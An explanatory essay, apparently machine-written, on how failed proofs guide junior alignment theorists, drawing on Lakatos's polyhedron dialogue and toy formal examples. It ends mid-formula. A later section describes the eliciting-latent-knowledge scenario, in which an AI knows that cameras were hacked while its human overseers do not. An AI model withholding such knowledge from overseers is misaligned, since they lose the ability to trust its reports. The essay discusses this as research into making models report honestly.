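# Failed proofs as feedback for junior alignment theorists

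## Why alignment theorists learn from proofs that fail

Alignment theory is research that uses definitions, models and proofs to study how people could make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. Experimental AI safety researchers, by contrast, train, probe and attack existing models. Much of alignment theory is called agent foundations, where researchers try to work out what an agent is (roughly, something that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others) and what must be true of any agent, whatever it is made from. The current arguments that powerful AI threatens humanity are conceptual. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail, a small research group, says it believes mathematicians can turn many parts of these arguments into theorems.

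One such proposal is that a system able to reach many different goals must contain a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in *General Agents Need World Models*. According to Dovetail's (2025) summary, a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) that achieves every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole environment. Dovetail then offered new fellows the project of finding a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result.

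Alex Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that he can't simply run an experiment, because the powerful agents he is concerned with do not exist yet and building one to see what it does would be fatally dangerous by default. He adds that existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. This is the weakest part of his case, and it gets weaker with each more capable model. An anonymous commenter replied that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic and available for study. If a theory of agency has nothing to offer about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about stronger agents. Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, but that after about three years he has no theory with claims strong enough to check.

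Experiments can test some of this work, but only late. In the same thread Cole Wyeth, another theorist, reported that he had used theory to predict that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data from an idealised mathematical source. Apparently they do. But a newcomer with a partial definition and a hunch usually has no experiment to run, so a failed proof is one of the few sources of feedback available.

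### A proof in three lines

In a toy version of the world-model proposal, a machine faces two buttons, A and B. Each button opens either the left door or the right door, and both buttons may open the same door. Someone requests a door, and the machine can press only one button.

The informal idea is that a machine which gets whatever anyone asks of it must know how its world works. Formalization is the replacement of such an idea by a mathematical definition. Here "how its world works" becomes a function $f$ from buttons to doors, and the machine becomes a function $\pi$ from requests to buttons. "Gets whatever anyone asks of it" becomes the condition that, whenever some button opens the requested door $d$, the machine presses one that does, so that $f(\pi(d)) = d$. "Knows" becomes the condition that anybody who holds the complete list of the machine's choices, $\pi$, could work out $f$.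 The argument then runs:

1. Whenever some button opens the requested door, the machine presses a button that opens it.
2. So, for each door, the button that the machine presses on request opens that door.
3. So the machine's two choices reveal what both buttons do.

Line 1 is the assumption, which the author asks readers to grant. Line 2 is a lemma, a smaller statement that the author proves on the way to the claim in line 3. Together, the lines form a proof if each one follows from the definitions and the lines before it. Line 3 does follow from line 2. If one press opens the left door and another opens the right, the presses must be on different buttons, so they cover both buttons.

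Suppose that both buttons open the right-hand door. When someone requests the right door, the machine presses A and succeeds. When someone requests the left door, neither button works, so line 1 permits either one, and the machine happens to press B. In a second world, A opens the right door and B opens the left, so the same two choices both succeed. The same list of choices fits both worlds, so nobody can work out the world from the list, and the claim is false.

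A case like this, which satisfies the assumption and falsifies the claim, is a counterexample. It also shows that the proof fails at line 2, which needs every door to have a button that opens it. The author never wrote that condition down, so it is a hidden assumption. If that condition is added, all three lines hold. Any theorem that recovers a world from an agent's successes has to exclude twins of this sort, which is why the result by Richens and colleagues depends so much on the set of goals.

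### Stalled proofs and refuted proofs

The same argument can fail in two ways, depending on when its author notices the problem. Suppose a mentee writes line 1 of a proof and cannot get to line 2. This is a stalled proof, an attempt that stops at a step the author cannot justify, and that step is the stuck point. On its own, a stuck point shows only that this mentee has not yet justified the step with the tools they have. The claim may be false, or it may be true once a missing condition is added. It may also be true as stated and provable by a technique the mentee has never learned.

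Suppose instead that the mentee writes all three lines, believes them, and shows them to a colleague who thinks of the two buttons on one door. This is a refuted proof, one that looked complete until somebody found an error or a counterexample. It provides more information, though how much depends on what the colleague found. An error in one step invalidates the argument but leaves the claim as open as before, while a counterexample to the claim shows that it is false as stated.

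Neither of these settles whether the informal idea is right. The buttons example shows that success at those two requests, under that definition of success, was too weak a requirement, not that capable agents can do without knowledge of their surroundings. In the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematical discovery, which he built on failures of this kind, counterexamples are most useful for refining concepts.

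### Why an essay would not have caught it

An essay could make the same argument by saying that capable agents succeed at many tasks, that nobody succeeds at many tasks without understanding how they work, and that capable agents therefore understand their world. It could read well enough without mentioning the impossible request, because nothing forces the author to decide what the agent does when it cannot succeed. The meaning of "understand" also changes, from something like competence in the middle of the argument to a map that somebody could extract by the end. A sympathetic reader doesn't notice the change, while an unsympathetic one objects to the conclusion without being able to identify the fault.

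Once the author has fixed $f$ and $\pi$, they can no longer make that slide. Readers can check whether line 2 follows, and they will find the same gap whether or not they like the conclusion. By contrast, when questions lack precision, disagreements about them become "a clash of intuitions", as Petillo puts it in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, a conversation with a theorist who works on mathematical theories for safe AI. Junior researchers also don't need someone senior to find the gap in a proof and correct them.

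This feedback has limits. People write proofs with gaps and readers accept them, which is why some proofs are later refuted. Even a flawless proof shows only that a claim follows from its definitions, not that the definitions fit the world. The three lines don't show whether "anybody holding $\pi$ could work out $f$" is a good account of knowledge. Similarly, a theorem about training may assume infinitely small steps, while real training takes finite ones and can reach a different result.

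AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that launched in July 2026, is a current example of this. It is named after AIXI, an idealised agent that its researchers treat as the theoretical limit of AI capability, and it analyses risks and safeguards as properties of AIXI variants. A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that a theorist can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that the systems companies actually train converge to it. The commenter argued that developers use reward as a signal to elicit behaviour they want, a role that AIXI's formalism leaves out. No proof about AIXI can decide between the two claims, and the founders write that their claim of convergence needs more rigour.

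The gap between a formal statement and the real problem it is meant to capture is wider in agent foundations than in most applied mathematics. Dovetail says its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that the task is to find definitions researchers will come to agree on. So when a proof fails, the mentee learns something definite about a formal statement but has to argue separately for what that implies about AI.

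### Who does the mentoring

Most of this teaching happens in short fellowships and small groups. Dovetail (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship for roughly four to six people, from keen undergraduates to postdocs, with regular one-on-one check-ins and two to five meetings a week. It warns that people seem to need about six weeks, more than half the fellowship, to absorb enough of the field to see how its concepts relate to the research problems. It also describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that the first job is to find the right formalism.

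MATS (2026) is a larger programme that now offers three fellowships a year. Its autumn cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December. The theory track is for people willing to spend time on problems where "the right formalization is itself part of the work". In Abram Demski's stream, on when humans can justifiably trust AI systems, fellows by default get an hour alone with the mentor each week and a two-hour group meeting. The stream's page describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Both weaknesses appear in failed proofs, and fellows need different help with each. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that hosts another stream, see their mentor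 for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon.

Three months is a short time to work on a hard theoretical problem. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the group's founder describes an earlier round in which four fellows worked about 1,000 hours between them. They spent most of the three months getting up to speed, and published explainers, opinion pieces and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The founder contrasts this with experimental projects, where a team can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the outcome within three months, and often has a coherent paper even if the result was unexpected. A theory fellow whose conjecture fails in week nine has nothing comparable to write up unless somebody knows how to learn from the failure.

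A mentee typically brings to the weekly hour a definition that has changed since last time, a statement they would like to be true, and a page of argument that works up to some line. Sometimes they bring an explainer of somebody else's theorem, which the retrospective recommends because writing one shows clearly where the writer's understanding ends. The mentor may know the details less well than the mentee expects. Dovetail's founder admits to being unable to keep up with four people's technical projects at once, even after handing them out. The hour goes better if the mentee can point to the line where the argument stops working.

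### What the mathematics is for

Some alignment researchers doubt that proofs, failed or successful, are what the field lacks. At ILIAD, a gathering of mathematically minded alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questioned whether anyone's agenda was really held up by an unsolved maths problem. Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo and one of the people behind AIXI Labs, responded in August 2026 in *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*. He largely concedes the point, writing that no one has a story in which even a machine that proved theorems on demand would yield safe superintelligence.

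Wyeth's explanation is that alignment theorists use mathematics in two ways. One is modelling, which means building a simplified representation of a real system in order to predict it, as when a theorist starts from simplified neural networks and works towards theorems that hold for real ones. He calls the other scrying, after the fortune-teller's habit of staring into a glass to learn about something else. For example, MIRI's researchers studied Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to become less confused about agents that form part of the world they reason about. They didn't plan to build anything out of the theorem. Wyeth thinks most of what ILIAD's attendees do is scrying.

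The lesson of a failed proof depends on the purpose of the two buttons. If they model a real machine, the counterexample shows that theorists can't infer the machine's world from its behaviour with those requests. If the buttons are there to provoke ideas, the false claim hardly matters, and theorists learn the difference between succeeding at goals and succeeding at goals that distinguish one world from another. One commenter on the essay described scrying in nearly these terms, as work in a small verifiable domain that gives quick, unambiguous feedback, in the hope that the lessons carry over to a larger setting.

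The weak point of scrying is the hope that thinking about one subject will produce ideas about another. Wyeth admits that there is no formal theory of how this works, and that he does not know how the two subjects must be related. He also warns of nerdsnipe, where a problem is so interesting that people forget what they wanted from it. He thinks this has stalled whole areas of academic learning theory, and guesses that modellers are a bit less prone to it because they can check their models against the world. Another commenter treats a famous open problem as a bet that solving it will require a theory worth having. The commenter's example of a bad bet is a conjecture that somebody disproves by applying standard techniques in the standard way. Someone who believed the conjecture learns almost nothing from that refutation, and a mentee should expect some failures of that sort.

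Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models have begun to generate valid proofs of minor theorems that working mathematicians can use. Wyeth expects proofs to become very easy to obtain, but he doubts that yes-or-no verdicts on all his existing conjectures would speed him up much, because he gets his next conjectures from the proofs and the intuitions behind them. A verdict of "false" on the three-line claim, for example, would not mention the two buttons on one door. He also worries that, even with full proofs to read, he and his research fellows would get much less practice at thinking in their subject than they have had from writing their own.

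## Lakatos on how counterexamples expose hidden assumptions

Imre Lakatos wrote his doctoral thesis at Cambridge on how mathematicians make discoveries. He published its main case study as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964, and his editors published it in the book *Proofs and Refutations* in 1976, two years after his death. The case study is a classroom dialogue in which a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters argue about a single theorem. The footnotes record which mathematicians held the pupils' positions. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) wanted to show that informal mathematics grows by "the incessant improvement of guesses" rather than by a steady increase in the number of certain theorems.

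The theorem is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. Let $V$ be the number of vertices (corners), $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces. The claim is that every polyhedron satisfies

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 and checked it on prisms, pyramids and other solids. The proof the teacher presents goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811.

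### Cauchy's proof on a cube

Cauchy's proof treats the solid as hollow, with a skin of thin rubber. It has three steps.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest of the skin flat on a blackboard without tearing it. The cube keeps its vertices and edges and loses one face, so the total falls to 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The drawing on the board is a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining their corners.
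2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel. The cube's drawing has five four-sided regions, so it needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take away the triangles one at a time. With each triangle goes either one edge, or two edges and a vertex, and in both cases the total stays the same. The last triangle has three vertices, three edges and one face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

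The total is 1 at the end, and nothing since the cut has changed it, so it was also 1 just after the cut. Putting back the missing face raises it to 2. Nothing in the argument seems to depend on the solid being a cube.

One pupil, Delta, is ready to call the claim a theorem, but three others each doubt a step. Alpha asks whether every polyhedron can be flattened after a face is removed, Beta whether a new edge always makes a new face, and Gamma whether a triangle can be removed only in the two ways listed. The teacher admits that he isn't sure. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that splits a claim into smaller claims, or lemmas, so in this sense people can prove something false. This is an unusual use of the word, but such a proof gives critics three lemmas to challenge, when before they could only look for a polyhedron that contradicted the claim itself.

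### Breaking a step, breaking the claim

Gamma first challenges the third step, the removal of triangles. In the cube's drawing, six of the ten triangles have no side on the outer boundary. Removing one of those takes away a face but no edge or vertex, so V − E + F becomes 8 − 17 + 9 = 0. The third step is therefore false as written, though the cube itself fits the formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, which refutes a step of the proof whether or not the claim is false. A global counterexample refutes the claim itself.

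The teacher repairs the step by allowing only the removal of boundary triangles. Gamma then removes them in an awkward order until three are left. The middle one shares an edge with one neighbour and only a corner with the other, and the total is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1. Removing the middle triangle takes away two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles and a total of 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The teacher weakens the claim again, saying only that *some* order of removal never changes the total. Another pupil, Kappa, objects that nobody has said how to find this order or shown that it exists. It does exist for any solid that passes the first step, but Lakatos credits the first proof to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

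Alpha's first counterexample to the claim itself is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it, so that its surface consists of two nested cubes. This doubles the number of vertices, edges and faces, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. The flattening step fails because cutting a face out of either cube leaves the other one closed. Simon Lhuilier found this counterexample within a couple of years of Cauchy's proof, when he saw clear crystals with opaque ones inside them in a friend's mineral collection.

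The most important counterexample in the dialogue is a picture frame. Lakatos gives only the total, 0, but the parts are easy to count if the frame consists of four pieces of wood with mitred (diagonal) joints. The front has four outer and four inner corners, and so does the back, which makes 16 vertices. Sixteen edges run around the outer and inner squares, eight run from front to back, and the joints add eight more, which makes 32. Each of the four pieces has four exposed faces, which makes 16, so the total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame also breaks the flattening step, because pumping air into a rubber frame would produce a ring, and a ring with a piece cut out of it still won't lie flat.

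The mitred joints matter. A frame cut from a single board has one undivided ring for its front and another for its back. It lacks the eight edges along the joints and has six fewer faces, so 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The formula holds for this frame even though the proof fails at the first step, because the hole lowers the total by 2 and each of the two ring-shaped faces raises it by 1. Someone who tested only the formula would have counted the frame as support.

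Lakatos's crested cube, a small cube standing in the middle of the top of a larger one, has a ring-shaped face but no hole through it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The flattening step works this time, but the step of drawing diagonals fails. The top of the large cube is now a square ring, and a single line from its outer edge to its inner edge leaves it in one piece, which adds an edge but no face.

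### What to do about the picture frame

Gamma advises the class to surrender, which means dropping the claim, forgetting the proof and trying something else, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. He is right about the claim, but forgetting the proof throws away an argument that works for cubes, pyramids and prisms, and then nobody finds out what those solids have that the frame lacks.

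Delta prefers to exclude the frame. He says a solid is a genuine polyhedron only if, through any point in space, at least one plane cuts it in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two separate places, so the frame is not a polyhedron, and the sentence "every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2" needs no change. This is monster-barring, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. Lakatos took the definition from Ernest de Jonquières, who proposed it in 1890 to exclude this same solid. Alpha suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem impossible to refute and leave nothing to investigate.

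Some disputes about definitions are legitimate, though. Johannes Kepler's "urchin", a spiky solid, has either 12 star-shaped faces or 60 triangular ones, depending on what counts as a face. The total is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 with the star-shaped faces and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 with the triangular ones. The teacher concedes that nobody can say whether the urchin is a counterexample until the class agrees on what a face is.

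Beta accepts that the frame is a polyhedron and that the claim is false. He proposes that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher asks about two triangular pyramids joined along an edge (6 − 11 + 8 = 3), and Beta has to add another exclusion. To be safe, he then restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, those with no dents or holes. Both moves are exception-barring, which means restricting a claim to cases thought safe without using the proof to find the boundary. A list of exceptions may always be incomplete. Lhuilier's editor believed that Lhuilier had found them all, but the joined pyramids were missing from the list for another twenty years. The restriction to convex polyhedra, on the other hand, excludes too much. An L-shaped block has a dent, but the formula still holds for it (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Beta chose convexity because convex solids had never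 caused trouble, although none of Cauchy's three steps mentions it.

The teacher asks which step the frame breaks, and then makes that step a condition of the claim. The new version covers every polyhedron that anyone can stretch flat after removing a face, and he calls such polyhedra "simple". This is lemma-incorporation, saving a claim by adding as a condition the step that the counterexample breaks. The frame drops out for a reason that somebody can state, and the L-shaped block stays in. The nested cubes and the joined pyramids drop out as well, under the same condition, without anybody having to list them. ("Simple" in this sense is a proof-generated concept, a definition that people adopt because it states what a proof needs. Uniform convergence, in the theory of functions, is a more famous one.)

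When Alpha produces the crested cube, Beta guesses that the next repair is to allow only triangular faces, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The proof failed at the step claiming that a diagonal always cuts a face into two pieces, so the teacher adds this as a second condition. Lakatos uses Beta's slip to explain why the method needs a close reading of the proof. Someone who wants to put the false step into the theorem has to write it down correctly, whereas someone who retreats to a safe region, where all the steps are presumably true, never has to find out which one was false.

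### Hidden lemmas and the cylinder

Gamma then offers a cylinder. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved side), two circular edges and no vertices, so the total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It can be stretched flat once its bottom is removed. It also has no diagonals, since a diagonal joins two vertices, so the statement "every diagonal cuts its face in two" is vacuously true. The cylinder therefore meets both of the theorem's conditions, but the theorem is false for it.

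Alpha, who earlier mocked Delta for barring monsters, calls the cylinder a joke. When that fails, he says everybody had always understood that the surface stays in one piece when it loses a face, and that a face that isn't a triangle has diagonals to cut it along. Gamma replies that nobody had stated either assumption until the cylinder came up. Lakatos calls such unstated assumptions hidden lemmas.

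A pupil called Lambda turns this into a rule. If the claim is false in some case, then some step of the proof must be false in that case too. If every written step holds, the false step must be an unwritten one, and the search continues until somebody finds it. Lakatos calls this the Principle of Retransmission of Falsity, but it is ordinary logic, since true assumptions and valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion. The search can take a long time. By Lakatos's account, J. C. Becker was the first to point out, in 1869, that Cauchy had silently assumed that all polyhedra were simple, and by then several people had published the counterexamples.

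A new condition also has to come from the reasoning in the proof; excluding the counterexample is not enough. Lambda points out that the condition "has at least 17 edges" would exclude the cylinder, which has two. It would also exclude the cube, which has 12 and satisfies the formula.

Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, set out the whole method as a list of stages, which they take from the philosopher David Corfield:

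1. Somebody makes a first, naive claim.
2. They give a rough proof, which splits the claim into lemmas.
3. Global counterexamples turn up.
4. They go back over the proof to find the "guilty lemma", the step that is false in the counterexample. It may have been hidden, or they may have blamed the wrong step.
5. They look for the same lemma in the proofs of other theorems.
6. They check whatever people had already deduced from the refuted claim.
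7. They treat the counterexamples as examples of something new, which may open up a new field.

It would be easy to stop after the fourth stage, with the guilty lemma safely built into the theorem. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains what that would miss. Once the theorem covers only simple polyhedra, the frame no longer contradicts it, but the theorem gives no information about frames either. If the aim was to understand polyhedra in general, that isn't much of a success. Currie therefore reads the method as two instructions, one to make the proof valid and another to look for a wider claim that covers the excluded cases, perhaps by adding a quantity that is zero for the original ones. Such a formula exists for polyhedra that have no ring-shaped faces and whose surface is all in one piece and never touches or crosses itself (which leaves out the nested cubes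 and the joined pyramids):

$$V - E + F = 2 - 2h,$$

where $h$ is the number of holes through the solid. The cube has $h = 0$ and the mitred frame has $h = 1$, which gives 2 and 0.

### A mentee without a counterexample

*Proofs and Refutations* opens with a proof that looks finished, and most of the progress comes from characters who present a solid that refutes it. A mentee's proof is more often stalled than refuted. The mentee has half a page of argument, a step they can't get past, and no counterexample.

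Part of the method still applies. The first of Lakatos's three rules is to try to prove a claim and refute it at the same time, by listing the doubtful steps and looking for counterexamples to each step and to the claim. Lambda says that this can begin from suspicion alone. Alpha explains that he found the picture frame this way. He could not justify the step that flattens the polyhedron, so he looked for a polyhedron that would not lie flat, and only then checked whether Euler's formula held for it. A mentee who is stuck on a step can do the same. Under the third rule, anyone who finds a counterexample to a step should check whether it also breaks the claim. The triangle in the middle of the cube's drawing breaks only the step, so the step needs a patch, but the picture frame also breaks the claim, so the claim has to change.

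In the toy proof about two buttons and two doors, a stuck mentee who tried the same search would soon find the door that no button opens. Replying that no realistic machine would face such a door would be monster-barring, while requiring every door to have a button that opens it would be lemma-incorporation.

The repaired proof also has a counterexample, which plays the same role as the crested cube. Suppose there are three buttons, where A opens the left door and B and C both open the right one. Every door now has a button that opens it. The machine presses A for the left door and B for the right, and succeeds both times without touching C. It would make the same choices in a world where C opened the left door, so its choices no longer show which world it is in. The proof fails at its last line, which depended on there being no more buttons than doors.

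But Lakatos is less helpful when the search turns up nothing. Lambda predicts that if nobody can refute the suspect lemmas, people will stop suspecting them and the proof will become respectable. A mentee has no finished proof to become respectable. The closest the dialogue comes to a stalled proof is Kappa's complaint about the order in which to remove the triangles. The missing statement was true, so no counterexample existed, and the argument for it came in 1941. Lakatos's rules would not have helped a reader in 1811 decide whether to keep trying, learn a new technique or look for a way round. The pupils never really lack technique, either. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the class is rather advanced, and that Cauchy and many other excellent mathematicians did not think of the pupils' doubts about the three steps.

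Polyhedra are also easier to work with than most things in alignment theory. The pupils had many undisputed examples before anybody tried to prove anything, and they could settle most arguments by counting. "Agent" and "goal" have no such stock of examples, and the mentee usually writes the definitions, so they can bar a monster with a small edit that nobody else may notice. However, the teacher thinks that proofs improve claims mainly in young, growing theories, and alignment theory is certainly young. In mature theories, the teacher thinks, the theorem may be just what people first guessed.

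### Objections, and some live evidence

The most common complaint is about Lakatos's choice of example. In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, the philosopher Brendan Larvor reports that critics often say no other theorem developed in quite the way the polyhedron formula did. He doesn't decide whether they are right, but he does say that refutations have turned out to be rare in mathematics generally, and almost non-existent in the twentieth century. If so, a method that depends on refutations describes very little of what mathematicians do.

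This objection has a fair answer, at least for mentoring. Historians of mathematics work mostly from publications, and authors remove false starts before they publish. Alpha notes in the dialogue that the naive claim and its counterexamples don't appear in the final theory. So we can't infer from a shortage of published refutations whether they are rare or common in drafts, which are what a mentor sees. Larvor still accepts a more modest part of Lakatos's account, that mathematical concepts develop under the pressure of trying to prove something, which doesn't require a dramatic counterexample every time.

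The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) makes a related objection. It disputes the idea that mathematicians change their central concepts through proofs and refutations, though it accepts that they change them for good reasons. It also accepts that the concept of an "Eulerian" polyhedron, one with a total of 2, was worth having because it picked out the polyhedra that are like a sphere. (As the frame cut from a single board shows, this is right only if there are no ring-shaped faces.) The objection seems a good reason not to read Lakatos as a general theory of mathematical progress. A mentor can accept it and still use the method, which requires only that failed proofs are one way to improve a concept.

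Currie raises a difficulty that affects mentors more directly, which is that Lakatos gives no test for telling useful stretching of a concept from the merely vexatious kind. Almost everyone accepts the picture frame as a fair counterexample, fewer accept the cylinder, and with enough ingenuity someone could define faces and edges for a continuous function and call that a polyhedron too. Currie suggests that stretching is useful when it leads to interesting new conjectures, but adds that this is hardly a satisfactory answer, since nobody can apply it in advance. Sigma, one of the pupils, suggests more practically that a statement need only be rigorous enough for the problem people want to solve. This gives some guidance in alignment theory. If the worry is about machines that reach many goals, a door that no button opens is a serious case because real agents receive impossible requests, but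 a machine with no buttons probably isn't worth a week of the mentee's time.

Lakatos called the dialogue a rational reconstruction, meaning a tidied version of events, and said that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". Currie finds no evidence for the book's claim that Cauchy dealt with exceptions to his theorem on limits of functions by marking out a safe domain. In a later essay, Lakatos himself argued that Cauchy had made no mistake in that theorem, at least by the standards of the theory he was working in. Even the work on polyhedra was less orderly than the dialogue suggests. Lakatos acknowledges in the footnotes that for decades mathematicians ignored the counterexamples, called them monsters or listed them as exceptions, and hardly anybody went back to the proof.

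Bağçe and Başkent reply that these departures do no harm, because Lakatos's subject was how theories change, not the exact historical record. Currie defends the order of the dialogue as good teaching because it moves from simple cases to complicated ones. He also thinks that Lakatos relied too much on agreement with history and did too little to defend the rules on their merits. That criticism seems right, so conceding the departures weakens Lakatos's case. If the events did not happen in that order, they are poor evidence that the method leads to discoveries. The logic is unaffected, since anybody can check that the frame breaks the flattening step, whoever noticed it first. But whether researchers make progress in this way depends on how people work, which the dialogue can't establish.

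Records of mathematicians at work are better evidence, and online collaborations sometimes leave complete ones. On 19 July 2011, the mathematician Terence Tao opened the third Mini-Polymath project, in which volunteers worked together on a problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They found a proof after about 150 informal comments. Alison Pease and Ursula Martin studied the discussion to find out what a machine would have to do to contribute as a person would. They distinguished four types of comment, about concepts, examples, conjectures and proof strategies. They returned to the use of examples in a later paper, *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2018).

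All four types appear in Lakatos's classroom, so the record gives his account some support. People trying to prove something do stop to try out cases and argue about concepts. But this was a single problem, and sorting comments by type doesn't show whether they came in Lakatos's order of proof, counterexample, then better concept. An Olympiad problem is also a poor test of what happens when the claim to be proved is false, as it may be for a fellow in alignment theory. The organisers had a solution before they set the problem, so the volunteers could refute each other's suggestions but not the statement they had set out to prove.

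## Stating a claim so that its failure is informative

The Mini-Polymath volunteers started from a statement the organisers had already made precise. A fellow in alignment theory usually has to write the statement as well as try to prove it, and its wording largely determines what they can learn if the statement turns out to be false.

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses sensor tampering as its main example. In it, an AI system guards a diamond in a room that people can see only through cameras. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the cameras so that they still show it, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching don't.

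A mentee might claim that an AI with several cameras knows whether the diamond is there, so people can find out by looking inside the AI. A colleague objects that one hack could take over every camera at once. The mentee can reply that in that case the AI didn't really know, or that cameras with a shared weakness aren't really several cameras. Both replies fit the claim as worded, and the mentee could answer the next objection the same way. In *Proofs and Refutations*, Delta had to propose a new definition of a polyhedron to exclude the picture frame, but the mentee hasn't defined "know" and so can exclude counterexamples without changing the claim's wording.

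Adam Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, describes how an argument that made perfect sense to a researcher can stop feeling tight, or how people can disagree about its terms, so that the point is either trivially wrong or trivially right. The researcher learns that one line of reasoning fails, but can't extract "a crystallized reason for the failure" that would be useful to anyone else.

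### Preparing the claim

Before attempting a proof, the mentee can write the claim with its quantifiers, list the assumptions, state what result would count against the claim, split the proof into subclaims and choose the smallest cases to test. The order matters because what would refute a claim depends on where it uses "every" and where it uses "some".

For the diamond, let a model be a list of formulas, one per camera, which state when that camera shows a diamond. The formulas are built from true-or-false facts, and one of these facts, $d$, is that the diamond is in the room. The mentee's claim now has two readings:

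- For every model, some formula is true exactly when the diamond is there.
- Some single rule, given any model, picks out a formula that is true exactly when the diamond is there.

If $M$ stands for a model, $\varphi$ for a formula and $R$ for a rule, these are

$$\forall M\,\exists \varphi:\ \varphi = d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists R\,\forall M:\ R(M) = d.$$

The first claim is trivially true, because the formula $d$ always works. The second is the one worth proving, because the part of an AI that represents the diamond isn't labeled. A mentee who wrote "we can always find out whether the diamond is there" could easily prove the first claim and believe they had proved the second.

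The assumptions are that any combination of facts can occur, that a camera shows a diamond if there is one or if somebody has hacked the camera, and that the rule can use the formulas but not the names of the facts. Without the last assumption, the rule could pick the fact named $d$.

The claim is only that some rule works, so one bad rule doesn't refute it, but a model that defeats every rule does. Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* gives a simpler example of how wording affects what can refute a claim. If a method is required to sort $n$ numbers in fewer than $2n\log_2 n$ comparisons, the limit for four numbers is 16, so a single list of four that takes 16 or more comparisons shows that the method fails. If the requirement is only that the number of comparisons grows no faster than $n \log n$, up to some constant, no single list can refute it, because the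 method's defender can always pick a larger constant.

The mentee can then split the proof into three lines:

1. The diamond affects every camera.
2. Nothing else affects every camera.
3. So the rule "choose the fact that affects every camera" picks out the diamond.

Line 2 fails in the smallest case, which has one camera, because hacking that camera affects every camera. So the claim needs at least two cameras, a condition that the word "several" had implied without anyone thinking about it.

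A case can also be too small to test a claim. Sorting the way card players sort a hand, by inserting each new card in its place, is slow for long lists, but it needs at most six comparisons for Xu's four numbers. It first exceeds his limit on a list of eighteen numbers in reverse order, where it needs 153 comparisons and the limit is about 150.

### Two cameras and a diamond

Xu's own example has two cameras, $x$ and $y$, which somebody can hack separately:

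$$x := d \text{ OR } h_x, \qquad y := d \text{ OR } h_y.$$

$h_x$ means that camera $x$ is hacked, $h_y$ means the same for camera $y$, and := means "is defined as". Xu looks for a direct translator, a formula that reports what the AI knows about the diamond. He says $d$ would be a good translator and "$x$ AND $y$" a bad one, and he asks whether "$d$ AND neither camera hacked" would also be acceptable, with only eight cases to check.

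| Diamond there ($d$) | $x$ hacked | $y$ hacked | $x$ AND $y$ | $d$ AND neither hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | **no** |
| yes | no | yes | yes | **no** |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The formula "$x$ AND $y$" is wrong in only one case, when the diamond is gone and the thief has hacked both cameras. A mentee who tried a few cases at random would probably miss it.

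The other formula is wrong in three cases, where it outputs "no" even though the diamond is there. It fails if the mentee required a translator to be true exactly when the diamond is there, but passes if they required only that a translator never report a diamond that has gone. A formula that always outputs "no" would also meet the second requirement. Xu's question therefore can't be answered until somebody decides what the translator is for.

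MacIver (2021) recommends giving every definition at least one positive example and at least one near miss, and explaining why each does or doesn't qualify. Here $d$ is the positive example and "$x$ AND $y$" is the near miss. A second positive example is also worth looking for. The blog post *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) defines a "special prime" as a prime $p$ for which $p+2$ and $p+4$ are also prime. Only 3 satisfies this reasonable-sounding definition, because one of $p$, $p+2$ and $p+4$ is always divisible by 3.

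With separate hacks, the three-line proof works. The diamond affects both cameras and each hack affects only one, so the rule picks out $d$. Xu then asks what happens if the hacks are strongly correlated. In the limit there is a single hack, $h$, so that $h_x = h_y = h$ and

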